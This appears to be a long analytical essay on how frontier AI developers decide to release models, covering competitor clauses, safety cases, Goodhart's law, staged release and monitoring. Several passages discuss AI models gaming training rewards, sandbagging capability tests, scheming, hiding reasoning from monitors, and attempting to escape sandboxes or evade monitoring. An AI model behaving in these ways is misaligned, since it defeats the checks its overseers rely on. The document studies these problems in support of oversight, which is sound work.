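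These cases show that companies will tune or delay a model to look better against competitors. Neither involved a safety test, so they do not show that a company has ignored a dangerous result to stay ahead. Evidence of that would be hard to find because developers do not publish their discussions about launches.

#### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's framework allows it to change its safeguards in response to a competitor. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and can then adjust the safeguards it requires for the same type of danger on three conditions:

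- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If they can easily get weapon-making instructions from a competitor's model, OpenAI's refusal to provide them may inconvenience honest researchers without stopping anyone dangerous.

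This argument is weaker if the two models have different strengths, since an attacker could benefit from using both. The third condition is also easy to meet when the competitor is careless. Suppose a competitor's safeguards stop 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 98%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 30% and still be more protective than the competitor. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

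The clause could also make a test score on someone else's model decisive. To confirm that a competitor's model has reached High, OpenAI would probably have to test it from outside, knowing less than the developer about how it works. A mistakenly high score would then give OpenAI a reason to weaken its own safeguards.

The public acknowledgement is a restraint, but it applies only when OpenAI formally uses the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already considers competitors' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require a separate announcement when the group does this.

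#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It removed that promise in version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

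In his November essay, Amodei says he wants Anthropic to stay near the front because he thinks its safety practices influence other companies most when it leads. He thinks those companies copy the practices partly because they compete with Anthropic for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Critics reject the idea that a careful company has to lead. thezvi points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others from second place. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. He would resume development only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

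Before the pledge was removed, Anthropic had to pause if safety tests found a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. Now the decision also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which the company would presumably judge partly from general benchmarks. If a typical lead lasts seven weeks, Anthropic may rarely have one it considers significant.

Anthropic has slowed down since then without a rule requiring it. It held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei said it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model. These delays count against the claim that the company always puts its competitive position first. But Anthropic alone decides whether to start or end a voluntary delay, whereas under the old pledge outsiders could argue that a pause was due.

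### Why committees rely on numbers

OpenAI's procedure shows why scores are convenient. Reviewers need little extra effort to compare a new model's automated scores with those of earlier models, and nobody has to agree on a standard in the week before a launch because the earlier scores already provide one.

A test score is easier for a release committee to act on than an expert's opinion. Suppose a model passes a biology test by scoring 70%, below the 80% threshold for concern, but a virologist who spent two days with it found its advice unusually helpful. The committee can record the score and the threshold in one line. To act on the virologist's opinion, it would have to decide how much weight to give one person's impression, then explain to the company's leaders why it wanted to delay a model that had passed.

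The score is also easier to defend afterwards. A board member or regulator can see that 70 is less than 80 without knowing any virology. If the model later causes harm, the people who approved it can point to a standard they followed, whereas people who delay a model on an expert's advice may never be able to show that they prevented any harm.

Laws that require tests and risk reports could strengthen this habit. The blogger thezvi supports such laws but worries that a company could satisfy them without becoming safer. For example, thezvi claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and uses another for its real decisions.

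Most of the evidence here is indirect because it comes from written procedures. Companies have also overruled favourable scores. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology although it scored below the mark on one of the four tests. A fixed mark may end the discussion when the result is good, but it still does more good than harm if it stops a company from explaining away a bad result.

### Goodhart's law

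Goodhart's law is that a measure stops working well when people make it a target. A safety score becomes a target when a developer needs a certain result to launch.

Suppose a developer tests whether a coding agent admits that it has skipped checks on its work. The graders count a report as honest if it mentions that some checks did not run. The developer then trains the model on similar tasks and rewards it for reports that meet this standard. The model might learn to describe its work accurately, or it might learn to end every report with a warning that some checks may not have run. The warning would raise its score just as much, but users still could not tell which checks it had skipped.

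Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that as models improve, they get better at gaming the rewards used to train them, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions.

A score can also become misleading without any training on the test. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 5% of situations. The developer runs each version through 200 test scenarios and will release one that fails at most six, or 3%. Each version should fail ten on average and has about a 12% chance of passing. But if the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The developer would probably release a version that seems to misbehave in at most 3% of situations, although its true rate is 5%.

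Real versions of a model have a lot in common, so their results are not fully independent and the effect is usually smaller. A developer can avoid most of the problem by testing the chosen version again on new scenarios and accepting the result. If it picks another version whenever the second test goes badly, the second test becomes part of the selection too.

Capability tests create a different temptation, because a low score makes release easier. A developer can stay below the threshold without changing the model by using weaker tools, writing worse prompts or allowing fewer attempts. This can happen without anyone cheating, because testers who get a reassuring score a week before launch have less reason to keep trying than testers who get a worrying one.

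### Releases without safety results

Sometimes a developer publishes capability scores without safety results. Mahajan and a co-author noticed this after they accidentally ran LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000. Pro did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it scored about as well without tools as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them.

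The researchers looked for OpenAI's safety results for comparison but found no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro. They also found none for GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI launched on 5 March 2026 with a card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They guessed that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best model for some biology tasks for about two months, during which outsiders had no safety results for it.

They later corrected part of their argument. Others had noticed the same omission with o3-pro in 2025, and the Pro products are probably not separate models. These products appear to use the same underlying model as the standard versions, with extra software that produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best.

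A commenter on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* suggested that OpenAI's position rests on the reasoning that its own software should not make a model dangerous if the company has shown that the underlying model is safe even when an attacker adds software to it. The commenter said OpenAI had given this explanation for o3-pro and implied it for later Pro products.

That reasoning is sound only if the original tests used software at least as good as the Pro version's. OpenAI did not assume this for GPT-5. It tested the Pro version separately on biology because the extra computing power could improve the results and the model was already near the High threshold. Mahajan and the co-author could not tell whether OpenAI had also tested GPT-5.4 Pro separately but not published the results. They thought it very unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, largely because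 OpenAI's classifiers also protected it.

The omission still matters because customers and outside researchers saw how capable the product was but not how that capability affected its risks. OpenAI's promise to publish its tests and reasoning covers only "major deployments", and the company decides which deployments are major. OpenAI could add a paragraph to the existing card to state whether it had tested the Pro version and, if not, why the earlier results still applied.

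Mahajan and a co-author propose that an independent team of one to three people run a standard set of safety tests on every important model that is released without a full card. They consider cost the main obstacle, although they think funders would be interested. The tests would come after release, so they could not replace a gate.

### Pressures in the other direction

The security incidents of 2026 gave developers strong reasons to slow down. OpenAI admits that the alignment evidence it now requires during training will slow its releases, according to IT之家.

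Staff have also objected. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reported that many employees believe their companies' unreleased models are too powerful to release safely. Some want to stop training new ones. Employees who knew about the models feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how widespread these views are. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back "even when it costs us".

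Employees have influence because they are hard to replace. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies often become interested in the same practices. But Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, objects that the final decision remains with chief executives who have large financial conflicts of interest. Marcus wants independent scientific panels to review models, as regulators review new drugs.

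Some objectors want companies to keep their best models for internal use. This would reduce misuse by the public, but it could also reduce testing, because an internal model doesn't have to pass the final review before release. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

#### Liability

A company that could lose a lawsuit has a reason to test more carefully. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep the threat of lawsuits but agree that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that the worst disasters could cost more than a company is worth, and beyond that point the threat of paying does not grow with the harm.

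Liability may also make scores more important. A company that has to prove it took reasonable care will want a written record of the tests its model passed. It may be less eager to commission a difficult study that could produce a worrying but uncertain result, because that result could later be used as evidence in court.

#### Investors after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

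Investors evidently did not panic when Amodei announced a six-week training delay on 30 November, but the rise in the share price that day is very weak evidence that they reward caution. The price rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, having fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes. The announcement was also not entirely new, because the prospectus had disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in October.

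Investors have also given Anthropic little reason to be more careful. The incidents did not appear to have discouraged prospective buyers before the listing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (2026).

Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because it might otherwise put investors' expectations first, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*. But private investors have expectations too, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time.

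#### Has testing become longer?

Developers now take longer over some of their most powerful models, as the delays to Mythos and to OpenAI's training runs show. They used much of the extra time to improve security, monitoring and alignment, which may do more good than further testing but does not mean that evaluations last longer. Developers still released other products quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the company's listing.

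Developers could state in each system card when they finished the version they released, when each group of testers received it, and when each test ended. These dates would show which results arrived in time to affect the release decision, and they would reveal almost nothing useful to attackers or competitors.

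## What a passed test does and does not show

A developer that releases a model because it passed its tests relies on six premises. If any of them is false, the model could be dangerous even though it passed.

| Premise | What test results can contribute | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer listed the right dangers | Open-ended searches sometimes reveal a new one | Threat models, records of incidents and outside critics |
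| 2. The tests track those dangers | Very little, since a test cannot validate itself | Studies that compare scores with what people can really do |
| 3. Testers drew out the model's full ability | Good support if better tools and fine-tuning no longer raise the score | An estimate of what users may add later |
| 4. The model behaved as it would in use | Some support from realistic tests and replays | Data from real use |
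| 5. The safeguards will hold | Good support if skilled attackers failed to get past them | Secure weights, and staff who can fix new weaknesses quickly |
| 6. Conditions will not change after release | None | Monitoring, and a rule for when to test again |

Passed tests cannot show that developers have identified every danger, because developers write tests mainly for dangers they have already thought of. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for frontier models, whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people use with them. Some dangers also combine categories that a framework treats separately. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind's framework covers misuse and misalignment but not a combination of the two, such as a malicious user working with a misaligned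 model.

Good elicitation makes a low score more informative, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. A developer can sometimes infer a maximum from the model's design. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data are enough to show that it cannot process sound. This reasoning is less reliable for agents that can obtain missing tools themselves.

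A test result can also become outdated. If a Gemini model stays below Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled tests are also below the danger level. But one of the abilities it tests for is situational awareness, a model's understanding of itself and its situation. Developers are working to increase this ability because it makes products more useful.

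### An illustration of what a pass is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and 40 of those pass. The other 800 are safe and 760 of those pass. In total, 800 models pass and 40 of them are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 5%.

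| What the model has passed | Dangerous models that pass (of 200) | Safe models that pass (of 800) | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that catches 80% | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| One test that catches 40% | 120 | 760 | 14% |
| Three independent tests that each catch 80% | 1.6 | 686 | 0.2% |
| Three tests that each catch 80% but make the same mistakes | 40 | 760 | 5% |

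Three tests are far better than one if their errors are independent, because a dangerous model is much less likely to pass all three by chance than to pass one. But the second and third tests add no information if they miss the same dangerous models as the first.

Real sets of tests probably fall between these extremes. Three sets of biology questions would all underestimate a model that deliberately underperformed or had poor tools. A question set, an expert red-team and a laboratory trial are more likely to fail for different reasons, so a developer with a limited budget may learn more from one of each than from three question sets.

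The starting chance of danger also matters. If it were 50% instead of 20%, a pass on the first test would still leave a 17% chance. A pass is therefore less reassuring for a more capable model, even if the test is just as good.

Nobody knows these figures. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, researchers would need a collection of models known to be dangerous. Models deliberately trained to hide an ability are only a partial substitute. The calculation is still useful because a developer must estimate how often its test would miss a dangerous model. Without even a rough estimate, the developer has little basis for saying how much a pass has reduced the risk.

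### How a safety case works

In a safety case, the developer has to defend the premises as well as report the scores. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says they are also common in aviation, and proposes them for AI for both self-regulation and government use.

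A safety case starts with a claim, for example that novices cannot use a company's chatbot to make a biological weapon. It then breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the model refuses dangerous questions and that monitors catch users who keep trying, with an argument for why these would together establish the main claim. Evidence, including test results, supports each smaller claim.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, reasons a step might be wrong. For instance, a banned user might open another account. The developer has to refute the defeater or change the argument or the system. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its writers have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

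Researchers have proposed three main types of safety case for AI.

| Type | Central claim | Main test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even if it or a user tried | Capability evaluations |
| Effective safeguards | The model might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards would stop it | Safeguard evaluations |
| Trustworthy behaviour | The model would not cause the harm even if it could | Propensity evaluations |

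In 2024, developers justified releasing models mainly by arguing that the models were unable to cause serious harm. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* describes how to make this argument for a model that might scheme, or secretly work against its developer. The developer maps the abilities the model would need and how they depend on each other, picks tasks that measure them, and uses the results to estimate how likely the model is to cause harm if it schemes. The developer therefore does not have to show that the model won't scheme.

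That approach stops working once a model is capable enough. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, undermine monitoring or deliberately fail capability tests. The developers would have to rely on safeguards or trustworthy behaviour. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6 Astra because it had rated the model Critical in cybersecurity.

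Trustworthy behaviour is probably the hardest of the three to establish. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and even thousands of runs without a failure cannot rule out rare ones.

### Google DeepMind's published case

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. To do so, a model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither, though lacking one would have been enough to support the argument.

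The weakest step is the claim that a model would need such stealth. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so it would stop most models too. The external review found little evidence for this analogy and gave two examples of great harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

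How much these examples weaken the argument depends on what counts as severe harm, which Google DeepMind's case did not define. The reviewers set their own minimum, which was $1 billion for financial losses. CrowdStrike's error would meet it, but Knight Capital's loss would not. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harming humanity significantly, and even CrowdStrike's error may fall short of that. The argument might hold if the company limited its claim to the worst catastrophes, but the claim would then not cover a model that caused several billion dollars' worth of damage.

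The reviewers thought the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack stealth in actual use. They reached a similar conclusion about situational awareness. Several of the stealth tests overlapped, so doing badly on all of them was weaker evidence of inability than the number of tests suggested. Google DeepMind also had not shown that the model performed as well as it could.

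The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or wrote it as research. As research, it was unusually clear, and the company published its tests so that others could use them. Outsiders could find the weak step only because Google DeepMind had set out its reasoning. Most system cards give outsiders much less to examine.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

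OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September extend safety cases to training, though the company doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines include a formal challenge, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Before a training run starts or continues, someone from another team writes a dissent report, looking for gaps in the safety case and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

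OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case. Training should pause automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause using experiments that alter parts of the training, then publish its findings.

The veto gives the head of safety more power over training than OpenAI's safety advisers have over release under its Preparedness Framework, because the CEO can overrule those advisers. It would make sense to extend the veto to releases, where the public bears more of the risk.

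In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This would provide much more evidence, because failed attempts are likely to be more common than successful ones. If OpenAI counted only successes, a model that kept trying to escape could have no recorded incidents until its sandbox failed.

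### Can a safety case hide a danger?

A long, well-organised document can persuade its readers without covering the danger that matters. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that exist mainly to approve a decision someone has already made. Similarly, thezvi worries that under OpenAI's guidelines a team could deal with every risk on its list and still miss one that isn't on it.

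One reply is that a good safety case includes a deliberate search for reasons to reject it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method in which the writers of a case record the defeaters, or reasons for doubt, that they found and how they responded. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case used this method. They tried to show that the model was unsafe and wrote three counter-cases, one of which challenged the company's reliance on human oversight. They also made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and found that it could do so through ordinary unreliability, without any scheming.

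This reply is stronger for faulty arguments than for missing dangers, because reviewers can check every step of a written argument but can add only the dangers they think of. It helps to have them write their own list of dangers before they read the developer's, as the Google DeepMind reviewers recommend.

Another criticism, from Feakins and colleagues, is that AI developers have tended to finish a model and then argue that it is safe because they could not find anything wrong with it. In aviation, engineers argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism by requiring evidence about training data, grading and containment, but they do not cover pretraining or the decision about what kind of model to build.

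The person who approves a release may not understand the safety case for it. Writing a safety case used to be good evidence that the writers understood the system, but an AI model can now produce a convincing one for people who don't. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers state what they do and don't understand, and that others test whether they can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it, and challenge it. The researchers worked through this for a fictional robotics company but have not tried the tests on real executives.

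#### Who reviews the case

OpenAI's dissenting author and senior reviewers all work for the company. It later brought in some outsiders, signing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study models' internal workings, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms under which Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

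These are good terms for a voluntary arrangement, but thezvi objects that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI still decides what to do with the findings.

Time is another obstacle to independent review. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Working full time, they might have finished in under three weeks, within the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests. But after that one round of criticism, the developer would still need time to reply, fix the problems and have the reviewers check the fixes.

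### What staged release adds

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This provides evidence about dangers nobody listed, behaviour in real use, and changes over time, all of which are hard to measure with tests before release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for long periods. When a small group of staff used the model, it failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had gone straight from the original tests to a full public launch, many more people would have encountered those failures.

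Staged release is also more independent of the developer's tests than another question set would be. In the illustration, a second, equally good independent check would lower the chance of danger from 5% to about 1%.

Early users are usually trusted employees or vetted customers, so a first month without incidents is good evidence about accidents but weak evidence about misuse. Some harms also take longer than a month to appear. A person who got useful advice on growing a virus might still be practising in a laboratory when the developer expands access.

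### What monitoring adds

Monitoring lets a developer check after release whether the premises still hold. If users find a new jailbreak, the developer can block it, suspend accounts, test the model again, or narrow or end access. In June 2026, the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. This was possible because customers used the model through Anthropic and did not have their own copies.

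A lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected a problem. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat. A developer can test its monitors by planting known misbehaviour and measuring how much of it they detect. It should repeat the test for each new model, since a newer one may reveal less of its reasoning.

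Developers also have to act on what they find. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents from tests and real use, including attempts to escape sandboxes and evade monitoring. With so many incidents, staff could easily overlook a serious one.

David Robinson, the former employee in that report, oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches. He argues that learning from problems after release "guarantees periodic failures", and that AI companies need layers of protection like those of nuclear power stations and busy airports. His criticism is strongest for failures that cause great harm the first time they happen. For smaller failures, a limited release can be the most efficient way to learn, if the developer can contain the damage and the people exposed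 to it have agreed to take part.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Staged release and monitoring help little once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it. It cannot publish the weights in stages either, because one early recipient could share them with everyone.

A safety case for publishing weights therefore has to rest mainly on evidence that the model could not do severe harm, even after a skilled attacker had fine-tuned it. The developer would also need to show a wide safety margin, since people can keep improving the model with better tools for years. Running the model as an online service first would help show what it can do, but not how people would use it with the safeguards removed.

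A developer cannot recall stolen weights, and some harms are irreversible even if it still controls every copy. Banning a user does not take back the weapon instructions they already received, and a monitor may detect a model's escape too late to stop it. For these cases, the developer needs its strongest evidence before release, when most of its evidence comes from tests.
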